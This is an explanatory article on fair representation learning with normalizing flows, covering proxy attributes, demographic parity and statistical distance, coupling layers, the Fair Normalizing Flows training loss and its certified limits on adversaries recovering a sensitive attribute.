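# Fair representations from normalizing flows: shared latent distributions, retraining cost and missing sensitive attributes

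## What is a fair representation, and what is a normalizing flow?

A fair representation is a recoding of data about people that hides a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and keeps enough of the rest to be useful for prediction. Fair representation learning, the branch of machine learning that produces such recodings, goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) by Zemel, Wu and colleagues. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network whose effect on probability densities can be computed exactly. Statisticians and engineers developed flows to model complicated data, without fairness in mind. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) used them to produce fair representations, because exact densities make it possible to calculate how much of the sensitive attribute is still recoverable.

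### Why deleting the attribute fails

Suppose a lender wants to share its loan applicants' records with other firms, which will train their own models on them. Each record holds the applicant's income, age, address, repayment history and sex. The lender does not want those models to treat men and women differently, so it deletes the sex column. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness.

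But other columns carry much of the same information. A feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. A proxy can be a single feature, such as the first name on a résumé, or a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history (both examples come from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). The classic case in lending is redlining, which *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes as using an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class.

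Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, removed gender from a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan and trained models to predict it from the remaining data. The best model's area under the ROC curve was 0.65. This is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Age and marital status were the strongest predictors, but the credit limit and the latest bill also helped. The remaining data therefore contained information about gender that a later model could use. Navya and colleagues treat this as proof of discrimination that ordinary audits miss, but the result doesn't support that claim, because 0.65 is a long way from reliable identification and the credit models in the same study passed all three standard fairness checks.

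The main reason not to delete the proxies as well is that they are often good predictors. For example, Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that the length of a credit history can reveal an applicant's age but is also very useful to an underwriter. Proxies can also be hard to spot. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, imagines a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its average correlation with membership may be small, yet a flexible model can use it to single out those few people. The legal scholar Gillis (2022), who simulated a lender on mortgage data from Boston, argues in *The Input Fallacy* that excluding inputs offers only a false hope of a non-discriminatory algorithm.

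### The data producer and the data consumers

Fair representation learning transforms the whole record rather than choosing which columns to keep. An encoder f turns a person's features x into a new list of numbers z, the representation. Some encoders also take the sensitive attribute a as input, so that z = f(x, a). The organization that holds the data shares only z with others.

This divides the work between a data producer and data consumers. The producer, here the lender, trains the encoder and applies it. The consumers train whatever classifiers they like on the resulting representations, for example to predict default or interest in a credit card. If the representations no longer separate the groups, no classifier built on them can separate the groups either, even if its builder doesn't care about fairness. Zemel and colleagues had the same arrangement in mind when they wrote of an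 impartial party and a vendor. McNamara and colleagues add a regulator to oversee the exchange, and suggest a credit bureau as producer and a bank as consumer.

The encoder is trained to preserve as much as possible about each person while removing whatever marks group membership, and these two goals compete. The 2013 method assigns each person a probability of belonging to each of a few prototype points, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties: the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing the original features, and the error in predicting the label. Later methods changed the encoder and the penalties, but still had to balance the same two goals.

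*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of vendor that the producer of a representation might distrust. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and ignores fairness, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate. A producer who guards against the adversarial vendor has also guarded against the indifferent one, because a vendor maximising accuracy cannot produce a larger gap between the groups than a vendor maximising the gap.

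The case for fair representations is much weaker when a single trusted organisation both holds the data and makes the decisions. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) conclude in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that the approach's only unique advantage is the separation between producer and consumer. They point out that neural encoders are hard to interpret, and that adjusting the outputs of a trained classifier is provably optimal if the decision-maker is allowed to use the sensitive attribute when deciding.

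### Measuring fairness, with one small example

Suppose the lender's encoder puts every applicant into one of three bands, and there are 100 applicants in each of two groups.

| Band | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 20 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 20 | 50 |

A bank receives only the bands and approves everyone in the high one.

**Demographic parity** requires that both groups receive the positive outcome at the same rate. The demographic parity distance is the gap between the two rates. Here the bank approves 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so the distance is 0.3.

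**Equalized odds** requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would not. If 50 people in group 0 would repay, 40 of them in the high band, and 20 people in group 1 would repay, 16 of them in the high band, the bank approves 80% of those who would repay in each group. Among those who would not, it approves 10 out of 50 in group 0 (20%) and 4 out of 80 in group 1 (5%). Madras and colleagues define the equalized odds distance as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates, which here is 0.15 + 0 = 0.15.

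These two criteria can conflict. A flawless classifier would approve exactly the 50 and the 20 who repay. Its equalized odds distance would be 0, but its demographic parity distance would still be 0.3 because the groups repay at different rates. The choice of measure depends a good deal on whether one trusts the labels. McNamara and colleagues note that if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, a measure that ignores them may be better.

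Both of these describe one particular classifier, and the producer cannot control which classifier a consumer builds. But the producer can measure how easily anyone could tell the groups apart from z alone. In this literature, an adversary is any model that takes a representation and predicts the sensitive attribute.

**Balanced accuracy**, the usual score for an adversary, is the equally weighted average of its accuracy within group 0 and its accuracy within group 1. The equal weighting prevents an adversary from scoring well by always guessing the larger group. If 90% of applicants belonged to group 0, always answering "group 0" would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. In the table, suppose an adversary answers "group 1" for the low band and "group 0" for the other two. It is correct for 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. No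 adversary can do better on this table, because in every band this one picks a group that is at least as common there as the other.

**Statistical distance**, written Δ and also known as total variation, compares the two groups' distributions directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, or half the integral when z is continuous:

Δ = ½ (|0.5 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

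A value of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap. Equivalently, Δ is the largest gap between the groups that any yes/no rule applied to z can produce. A downstream classifier is such a rule, so its demographic parity distance cannot exceed Δ. However the bank redraws its approval rule, the gap cannot exceed 0.3. Approving only the middle band would bring it to 0, at some cost to the bank. For equalized odds, the same argument gives one bound for the people who would repay and another for the people who would not, and the two bounds are added.

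Δ also determines the best possible adversary's balanced accuracy. An adversary's balanced accuracy is ½ × (share of group 0 it labels 0 + share of group 1 it labels 1). The share of group 0 it labels 0 is one minus the share it labels 1, so this equals ½ × (1 + share of group 1 it labels 1 − share of group 0 it labels 1). The largest possible difference between those two shares is Δ, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. With Δ = 0.3 that gives 0.65, which matches the count above. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) states the same relation in reverse, that twice the best adversary's balanced accuracy, minus one, bounds the demographic parity distance of every downstream classifier.

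### Adversarial training

In practice, representations usually consist of many continuous numbers, and finding the best adversary is itself a hard problem. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) proposed the most prominent solution, which is to train an adversary alongside the encoder. In the version by Madras and colleagues, training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the encoder and a classifier to make the label easy to predict and the attribute hard to recover. The second holds them fixed and improves the adversary. If the adversary ends up no better than chance, the producer declares the representation fair.

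That conclusion depends on how strong the adversary is. Training uses one family of models, perhaps networks with a single small hidden layer, so the result is only a lower bound on what someone else might recover. The bound can be far too low. Suppose group 0 is split equally between z = −1 and z = +1, and all of group 1 is at z = 0. An adversary restricted to a single cut-off on z can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.75, but one that can use the distance from zero is right every time. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that downstream users with more powerful models than the producer's might recover the attribute, and later attacks on adversarially trained encoders did recover it. McNamara and colleagues noticed early that this also gives whoever tests a representation an incentive to use a weak learner, which makes the representation look fairer than it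 is.

### Normalizing flows

For a given z, the best adversary compares the densities of group 0 and group 1 at that point and guesses the group with the higher density. These densities are hard to compute for an ordinary neural network because it may send many different inputs to the same z, and the density there depends on all of them. Balunović and colleagues call the calculation intractable for standard encoders, even for a producer who knows the density of the original features perfectly, but it is routine with a normalizing flow.

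A flow is a differentiable function with a differentiable inverse. As Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, this means the input and output must have the same dimension, so a record of ten numbers becomes a representation of ten numbers. "Flow" refers to the path that data points follow through a chain of simple transformations. "Normalizing" refers to the most common use, in which the chain turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, typically a multivariate normal.

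Because the function is invertible, each z comes from exactly one x, and a single correction converts the density at x into the density at z. Start in one dimension with z = 2x, and let x be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1. The function stretches the interval to run from 0 to 2. The people with x between 0.4 and 0.5, a tenth of the total, now lie between 0.8 and 1.0. The same tenth occupies twice the width, so the density there must be ½. For any starting density p, the new density q is

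q(z) = ½ · p(z/2)

The factor ½ is one over the slope of the function. If the function curves, its slope varies from point to point, and the factor at each point is one over the slope there.

With several features, the slope becomes a matrix. The Jacobian J lists how each output changes with each input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the function enlarges a very small region around x. Doubling one feature and tripling another, for instance, multiplies areas by 6 and divides the density by 6. The general change-of-variables formula reads

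q(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|, where x = f⁻¹(z)

For a chain of functions, the determinants multiply, so their logarithms add. This is why we can stack many simple layers in a flow and still compute the density exactly.

The formula could be useless in practice if the inverse or the determinant takes too long to compute. For a general D-by-D matrix, the time to calculate a determinant grows with the cube of D, so going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the work by about a thousand. Training requires computing the determinant repeatedly for every record.

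The coupling layer gets around both problems. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, split the features into two parts, x₁ and x₂. The layer copies the first part unchanged and uses it to decide how to scale and shift the second:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are neural networks, as complicated as one likes. To run the layer backwards, note that y₁ is x₁. Anyone holding the output can feed y₁ into s and t, get the same scale and shift as before, and undo them:

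x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁))

Inverting the transformation doesn't require inverting s or t. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the networks give a scale factor of 2 and a shift of 5 for x₁ = 1. Then y₁ = x₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. To recover x₂, we feed y₁ = 1 to the networks, which give the same scale factor and shift, so x₂ = (11 − 5)/2 = 3.

The determinant is just as easy to compute. The first part of the output does not depend on x₂, so one corner of the Jacobian is a block of zeros and the matrix is triangular. Its determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, which are 1 for each copied feature and the scale factor for each changed one. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the outputs of s. In the example, the determinant is 2. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of features, and the calculation does not involve t, however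 complicated its dependence on x₁.

One coupling layer leaves half the record unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues alternate the halves, with each layer changing the features that the previous layer copied. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, still presents coupling as a central principle of practical flows. *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) gives a more general form in which any invertible function of one variable can replace the scaling and shifting.

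Papamakarios and colleagues prove that for any two continuous distributions of the same dimension that meet certain conditions, including a density above zero everywhere, some invertible, differentiable function carries one exactly onto the other. Training may still fail to find such a function. The proof also doesn't apply directly to categorical features such as marital status, which have no density in this sense.

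If the producer encoded everyone with the same flow, an adversary who knew the flow could invert it and recover the original features, including proxies for the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues prove more generally that a deterministic one-to-one encoder preserves all the information about the sensitive attribute in its input. Balunović and colleagues avoid this by training a separate flow for each group, so that someone looking at z does not know which of the two inverses to apply.

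## How do two invertible encoders give two groups the same latent distribution?

Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) trains its two encoders, f₀ for group 0 and f₁ for group 1, until both groups have nearly the same latent distribution.

The simplest case has one feature, say a standardised credit score. In group 0 the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In group 1 the standard deviation is also 1, but the mean is 2. The statistical distance Δ between the groups is 0.683. The best adversary guesses group 1 for any score above 1, and its balanced accuracy is 84.1%. Now let f₀ leave scores unchanged and let f₁ subtract 2:

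f₀(x) = x

f₁(x) = x − 2

The encoded scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so Δ is 0 and no adversary can guess the group from them with better than 50% accuracy. A member of group 0 with a score of 0.5 and a member of group 1 with a score of 2.5 both become z = 0.5.

Here we can write down the encoders by looking at the two distributions. With more features and less regular distributions, the producer has to train them, which requires a way to measure how far apart the groups still are in the latent space.

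### Computing the latent densities

In FNF, the producer estimates the densities of the original features, p₀ and p₁, and then uses the flows to compute the latent densities. The latent distribution can have any shape, provided both groups share it, whereas most uses of flows make it normal.

The density estimate is a separate model from the encoder. For a dataset of US communities, where the label is whether violent crime is above the median, Balunović and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to one group and a mixture of two to the other. For law-school applications, they used a mixture of eight for each group. The medical claims data required a more flexible estimate, so they used flows for the densities as well as the encoders. The method works with any differentiable density estimate, and three estimators gave similar results on the crime data. They also dropped features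 to make estimation easier, keeping six of the 128 attributes in the crime data and three in the law-school data.

Once p₀ and p₁ are fixed, the change-of-variables formula gives the two latent densities, q₀ and q₁, at any point z:

q₀(z) = p₀(x₀) / |det J₀(x₀)|, where x₀ = f₀⁻¹(z)

q₁(z) = p₁(x₁) / |det J₁(x₁)|, where x₁ = f₁⁻¹(z)

Here x₀ and x₁ are the records that map to z in groups 0 and 1, and J₀ and J₁ are the Jacobians of the two encoders. In the credit example, z = 0.5 corresponds to x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2.5. Both encoders have a slope of 1, and both densities are 0.352. If f₁ left the scores unchanged, x₁ would be 0.5 and q₁ would be only 0.130, so an adversary would guess group 0.

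The determinant matters when the groups differ in spread. If the standard deviation in group 1 were 2 instead of 1, the right encoder would be f₁(x) = (x − 2)/2. At z = 0 the group 1 record is x₁ = 2, where p₁ is 0.199. Dividing by the encoder's slope of ½ gives a latent density of 0.399, the same as in group 0.

Once the producer can compute q₀ and q₁ at any point, it can estimate Δ, and with it a limit on every adversary's accuracy.

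### The training loop

The training algorithm takes five inputs: the number of steps N, the batch size B, the two densities p₀ and p₁, and a fairness weight γ between 0 and 1. It starts with two untrained encoders, f₀ and f₁, and an untrained classifier h, which predicts the label y from z.

1. Draw B people from each group. In practice these are real records, because the classifier also needs their labels.
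2. Encode each person with the encoder for their own group.
3. For each encoded member of group 0, compute log q₀(z) − log q₁(z). The average over the batch is L₀.
4. For each encoded member of group 1, compute log q₁(z) − log q₀(z). The average is L₁.
5. Compute the classification loss L_clf, which measures how badly h predicts the labels, and combine the three: L = γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ)L_clf.
6. Change the parameters of f₀, f₁ and h slightly, in the direction that reduces L.

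Step 3 depends on invertibility. To find q₁ for a member of group 0, the program encodes the person with f₀, applies the inverse of f₁, and looks up how common the resulting record is in group 1. If that record is much rarer in group 1 than the original is in group 0, after allowing for how the encoders stretch the data, the person adds to the loss.

In the credit score example, both encoders leave the scores unchanged before training. A member of group 0 with a score of 0.5 contributes log 0.352 − log 0.130 = 1. Another member, whose score of 1.5 is closer to group 1's mean than to group 0's, contributes −1. The average over all of group 0 is L₀ = 2. By symmetry, L₁ is also 2, so L₀ + L₁ = 4.

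Now let f₁(x) = x − b, where b is the only adjustable parameter. The sum becomes

L₀ + L₁ = (2 − b)²

With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update moves b a fifth of the remaining distance to 2. Starting from 0, b goes to 0.4 and then to 0.72.

The encoders are trained without the labels when γ = 1 and only on the labels when γ = 0, in which case they may separate the groups completely. Balunović and colleagues examined both extremes on the crime data by running each encoded community backwards through the other group's encoder. With γ = 0, the communities in one cluster had an average log-density of −4.3 in their own group, while their counterparts had −130.1 in the other, so an adversary could almost always tell the groups apart. With γ = 1, the figures were −2.8 and −3.0.

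Training on the larger of γ(L₀ + L₁) and (1 − γ)L_clf, instead of their sum, gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and statistical distance on the crime data.

### Why the loss does not use the statistical distance itself

Gradient descent can't minimise Δ directly, although Δ would be the more natural objective. Estimating Δ from a batch means counting how many people in each group the best adversary assigns to group 1. A tiny change to an encoder usually changes none of those guesses, so the count stays the same until a guess flips and the count jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Log-densities, however, change smoothly with the encoders, so their slope can guide training.

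L₀ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q₀ to q₁, which is the average of log(q₀/q₁) over group 0. L₁ estimates the divergence in the other direction. Each divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Their sum, the symmetrised KL divergence, also limits the statistical distance:

Δ² ≤ ¼ [KL(q₀, q₁) + KL(q₁, q₀)]

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Δ² is at most half of either divergence. Averaging the two versions gives the formula. (The paper's own proof leaves out the ½ in the definition of total variation, which would make Pinsker's inequality false, but the lemma itself is correct.) The credit example shows how loose the limit is:

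| b | L₀ + L₁ | Upper limit on Δ | Actual Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 |
| 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One direction alone would be unreliable. Suppose half of group 1 lands where nobody from group 0 does, and the other half has exactly the distribution of group 0. For every member of group 0, q₀ is then twice q₁, so L₀ is only log 2, or about 0.69, even though an adversary can identify half of group 1 with certainty. L₁ is infinite because it averages over all of group 1, including the half where q₀ is zero.

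The KL loss weights people differently from Δ. If log q₁ exceeds log q₀ by 130 for 1% of group 1, those people add 1.3 to L₁ but at most 0.01 to Δ. A few unusual people may therefore strongly influence training while hardly affecting Δ.

### Keeping the label while hiding the group

In the credit example there was no label to preserve. Balunović and colleagues give a second example that has one. Each person has two features, and each group forms two round clusters:

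| Group | Cluster centre | Label of nearly everyone in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 3) | 1 |
| 0 | (−3, 3) | 0 |
| 1 | (−3, −3) | 1 |
| 1 | (3, −3) | 0 |

The label is 1 when both features have the same sign. The second feature alone almost always gives the group away, since it is positive in group 0 and negative in group 1. The solution is to reverse both signs for group 1:

z = (−1)ᵃ x

This moves the cluster at (−3, −3) onto (3, 3) and the cluster at (3, −3) onto (−3, 3). The groups now have identical distributions, and people with label 1 are on the right in both. A classifier that checks only whether the first number in z is positive is wrong about once in 740 cases.

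Adding 6 to the second feature of everyone in group 1 would also align the groups perfectly. But it would put people with label 1 from group 1 on top of people with label 0 from group 0, and the reverse in the other cluster. If the groups were the same size, a classifier would be right only half the time. L₀ + L₁ is zero for both solutions, so the first is better only in its classification loss. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) proves that every perfectly group-fair model implies some matching of people across the groups, so a choice of matching is unavoidable.

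Balunović and colleagues trained FNF and an adversarial method on this example with 100 random seeds each. FNF reliably found representations that hid group membership. Adversarial training was unstable and seldom reduced the accuracy of recovering the sensitive attribute to 50%, even though a perfect solution exists and can be written in one line.

### Categorical data

Many records contain only categories, or numbers sorted into bands. If we call each possible combination of values a cell, an invertible encoder for such data can only rename the cells, and each cell keeps its whole probability under the new name. The producer can therefore compute the best encoders directly from the estimated probabilities, without gradient descent. Balunović and colleagues did this for census income data and for Florida criminal records.

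The rule is to sort the cells by probability within each group and match them by rank. Group 0 keeps its cell names. The rarest cell of group 1 takes the name of the rarest cell of group 0, the next rarest takes the name of the next, and so on. With three cells:

| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1, original | Group 1, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 (from C) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 (from B) |
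| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 (from A) |

The renaming reduces the statistical distance from ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4 to ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, and the best adversary's balanced accuracy from 70% to 55%. Renaming cannot remove the remaining 0.1, because it cannot turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

No other renaming gives a smaller total difference than matching by rank. If the rarer of two group 0 cells is paired with the more common of their two group 1 partners, swapping the partners never increases the total difference. Repeating such swaps turns any pairing into the matching by rank.

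Because this rule ignores the labels, it can greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that the groups are equally large and that in both, 90% of people in cell A repay their loans, 60% in cell B and 10% in cell C. On the original cells, a bank that predicts repayment for A and B and default for C is right 81% of the time. Matching by rank gives the name A to the worst borrowers in group 1, so a classifier can't distinguish them from the best borrowers in group 0. The most accurate classifier on the renamed cells is right only 57% of the time.

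As a remedy, Balunović and colleagues construct a second, label-aware matching. They divide the cells by the label a classifier predicts for them and match by rank within each part. In the example, A and B form one part and C the other, so the A and B of group 1 swap names and C stays where it is. Accuracy returns to 81%, but Δ also returns to 0.4. The classifier predicts repayment for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and this matching never changes a predicted label, so the distance can't fall below 0.4, the difference between those rates.

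To get something in between, they choose between the two matchings at random, and γ sets the odds. If we toss a fair coin for each member of group 1, the results are:

| Matching | Δ | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By rank | 0.1 | 57% |
| Coin toss between the two | 0.15 | 67% |
| Label-aware | 0.4 | 81% |

### Forerunners: alignment flows

Researchers used flows to align datasets before anyone applied them to fairness, either to translate one kind of image into another or to adapt a classifier to data from a new source. *AlignFlow* (Grover, Chute and colleagues, 2019) gives each dataset its own flow into a shared latent space. It translates an image from dataset A to dataset B by running A's flow into the latent space and then B's flow in reverse. Translating the result back gives exactly the original image, which earlier systems achieved only approximately. The loss can combine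 a term that trains each flow to map its dataset to the same normal distribution with an adversarial term that uses critics trained to distinguish translated images from real ones.

*Log-Likelihood Ratio Minimizing Flows* (Usman, Sud and colleagues, 2020) removes the adversary and one of the two flows. It trains a single flow T to move dataset A onto dataset B, and evaluates the result with three density models, one fitted to the moved data T(A), one to B, and one to both. The shared model can never fit better than the two separate ones, and it fits equally well only if one model is the best description of both T(A) and B. The loss measures how much worse the shared model fits.

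Because T is a flow, the change-of-variables formula gives the private model's fit to T(A) without refitting the model whenever T changes, apart from an error term that vanishes when the models describe A and T(A) equally well. Without the formula, the need to refit would make this an adversarial problem again. For two normal distributions, the solution stretches and shifts A so that its mean and variance equal those of B. For the credit scores, with group 1 as A, this again gives x − 2.

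Usman and colleagues also criticised AlignFlow. They argue that two flows trained separately each map their data to the normal distribution in their own way, so points that land close together may have nothing in common. When they joined two such flows to turn handwritten digits from one collection into the style of another, the results looked like genuine digits but were often the wrong ones. The same mismatch occurs in the four-cluster example if we add 6 to the second feature, and it is why FNF needs a classification loss.

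Their own method had trouble with datasets that start far apart. In one example with two-peaked distributions, the gradient shrank exponentially with the square of the distance, leaving almost no gradient to train on. When they tried to align the digits pixel by pixel, the loss never reached zero, which at least made the failure visible. By contrast, the gradient of the FNF loss in the credit example grows as the gap widens.

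AlignFlow and the single-flow method turn out to be closely related. Cho, Gong and Inouye (2022), in *Cooperative Distribution Alignment via JSD Upper Bound*, use one flow per group and a shared density model Q for the latent space. They minimise the average over all groups of

−log [Q(z) · |det J(x)|]

and prove that this is equivalent to minimising an upper bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how different distributions are. AlignFlow without its critics is the case where Q is always a standard normal distribution. The single-flow method is the case where one of two flows leaves its data unchanged. Cho and colleagues instead learn Q and all the flows together, and their method extends to any number of groups. On a dataset that they split into eight groups, it aligned the groups better than AlignFlow with less than half as many parameters (2.0 million against 4.5 million).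 This could be useful for attributes such as race or age band, since Balunović and colleagues tested only two groups at a time.

FNF differs from the alignment flows that preceded it mainly in needing p₀ and p₁. Encoding a group changes its entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is, by the average log-determinant of the flow. The entropy of the original data is unknown but constant, so alignment flows can ignore it in training. As a result, the loss of Cho and colleagues can be used to tell which of two sets of encoders is better, but not how far apart the groups remain. Estimating p₀ and p₁ beforehand takes extra work and can introduce error, but it allows FNF to estimate Δ.

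Balunović and colleagues distinguish their method from alignment flows, which learn the density and the transformation together. They think different parties should handle the two in fairness applications, and suggest that regulators set the rules for density estimation and industrial partners carry it out. In their own experiments, they did both jobs themselves. FairNF, which Cerrato and co-authors published at about the same time, is closer to the single-flow method because it translates everyone into the feature space of one chosen group. It does not use exact densities to compute a guarantee.

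### Recent work on matching groups

FNF tries to give the groups the same distribution overall. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compare this with matching the groups separately among people with the same label. They adapted FNF to do either and tested it on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the Dutch census data, they first removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, to make the groups more different:

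| Dutch census data | No matching | Matching whole groups | Matching within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Best AUC for recovering the attribute | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Matching whole groups nearly eliminated the demographic parity distance but made the equalized odds gap six times as large. No useful classifier can satisfy both criteria when the groups have different rates of positive labels. Matching groups within each label leaves the attribute partly recoverable, because a representation that predicts the label also gives some information about the group.

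Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer matching whole groups. That is too strong for the situation fair representations were meant for, in which a producer distrusts the consumers and wants the attribute to be unrecoverable. Matching within labels can't achieve that when label rates differ between the groups, and it also assumes the recorded labels are correct. The argument is much more convincing for a hospital that trusts its diagnoses and builds its own classifier.

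In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) keep the common latent distribution but drop the flows. They call FNF the state of the art but object that flows need special layers, can't reduce the number of features, and require a separate network for each group. They instead train one ordinary network for everyone and push each group's representations towards a standard normal distribution. They measure the mismatch with the characteristic function, the average of e^(itz) over a group, where i is the square root of −1. Two distributions are identical exactly when their characteristic functions agree for every t. The penalty is the squared difference between the group's characteristic function and that of a standard normal, e^(−t²/2), averaged over randomly drawn values of t. For the original credit scores at t = 1, the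 squared difference is 0 in group 0 and about 1.04 in group 1.

This needs only samples, with no density estimates, inverses or determinants. But without densities the producer can't calculate how well the best adversary would do, so Sinigaglia and colleagues measure fairness by training adversaries. Their results give only a lower limit on the best adversary's performance. They also offer a simplified version for classification, with formal guarantees for some common types of classifier.

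Flow matching, a newer way of training flows, has been very successful at generating images. A network learns the velocity at which points should travel along chosen paths from one distribution to another, which is a simple least-squares problem. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Matching via Generalized Consistency Models*, argue that this can't be applied directly to training an encoder, because the chosen paths fix the mapping in advance and the training doesn't measure how far apart two distributions are. They add a second network that maps any point on a path directly to the path's end. If the encoder's outputs already follow the target distribution, and the paths are suitable, this network leaves them where they are. The encoder's loss is therefore the squared distance by which the second network moves its outputs. They tested the method on two-dimensional toy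 data and handwritten digits, without a sensitive attribute, and flow matching does not yet seem to have been used for fair representation learning.

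## What does the method guarantee against someone trying to recover the attribute?

Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) gives the producer a certificate, which is a computed upper limit on how well any adversary can recover the sensitive attribute, whatever model the adversary uses. FNF also certifies a limit on the unfairness of every downstream classifier. These guarantees hold for the estimated densities of the two groups, so how well they hold for real people depends on how accurate those estimates are.

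### The best possible adversary

Think of an adversary as a rule μ that looks at z and answers 0 or 1. It labels some share of group 1 as "1" and some share of group 0 as "1", and the gap between the two shares is

∫ (q₁(z) − q₀(z)) μ(z) dz

The rule μ only determines which points z count towards the integral, so the integral is largest when μ is 1 wherever q₁ is greater than q₀ and 0 wherever it is smaller. The best adversary therefore guesses the group with the higher latent density (Lemma 5.1 of Balunović and colleagues). The gap it achieves is the statistical distance Δ, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2.

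In the credit score example, suppose that training stops halfway and f₁ subtracts 1 instead of 2. The encoded scores then have mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1, and the two densities cross at z = 0.5. The best adversary guesses group 1 for any encoded score above 0.5, which includes 69.1% of group 1 and 30.9% of group 0, so Δ is 0.383 and its balanced accuracy is 69.1%. A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 has a demographic parity distance of 0.383, the largest that any approval rule can produce.

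The best adversary's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the crossing point. An earlier method by Feng and colleagues limits only adversaries whose output changes gradually with z, so its limit does not apply to the best adversary.

### Why the encoder has to be invertible

To apply this rule, the producer must know q₀ and q₁ at any z. The change-of-variables formula provides them for a flow, but not for an encoder that can't be inverted. Suppose an encoder turns a standardised score x into its absolute value. Both 0.5 and −0.5 become z = 0.5, so the latent density there is p(0.5) + p(−0.5). Adding two densities is easy, but when an ordinary network turns ten features into three numbers, infinitely many records may share a z, and there is no practical way to add up their densities.

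Producers who use adversarial training have to make do with the best adversary they can train. Balunović and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by attacking three such encoders on census income data, where the sensitive attribute is sex. The figures are the adversary's accuracy in per cent:

| Encoder | Adversary of the kind used in training | Another adversary | Computed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
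| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.68 | 74.50 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00 | 85.18 | none |
| LAFTR (Madras and colleagues) | 72.05 | 84.58 | none |
| FNF | – | 59.56 | 61.12 |

MaxEnt-ARL seemed to hide the attribute perfectly until the attackers added a simple preprocessing step. Against LAFTR, they only needed a bigger network, with three layers of 200 neurons instead of one layer of 8.

### How many samples the estimate needs

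Even when the producer knows both densities, it usually can't compute the integral for Δ exactly. It can compute an estimate, Δ̂, by encoding n people from each group, applying the best adversary's rule to them, and taking the difference between the two groups' shares labelled "1".

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n bounded values is likely to stray from the true mean. Here it implies that each group's share is within ε/2 of its true value, except with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). Both shares are that accurate with probability at least (1 − 2·exp(−nε²/2))². Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives Lemma 5.2:

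n ≥ −2 · log[(1 − √(1 − δ)) / 2] / ε²

With that many people from each group, Δ is at most Δ̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is −4.37, so n must be at least 8.74/0.0025, or about 3,500 people per group. If the estimate is then 0.20, the producer can be 95% confident that Δ is no more than 0.25 and that no adversary's balanced accuracy exceeds 62.5%. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement only to about 4,800 people per group, but reducing ε to 0.01 at 95% confidence increases it to about 87,000. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of features, because the adversary's rule is fixed before sampling starts.

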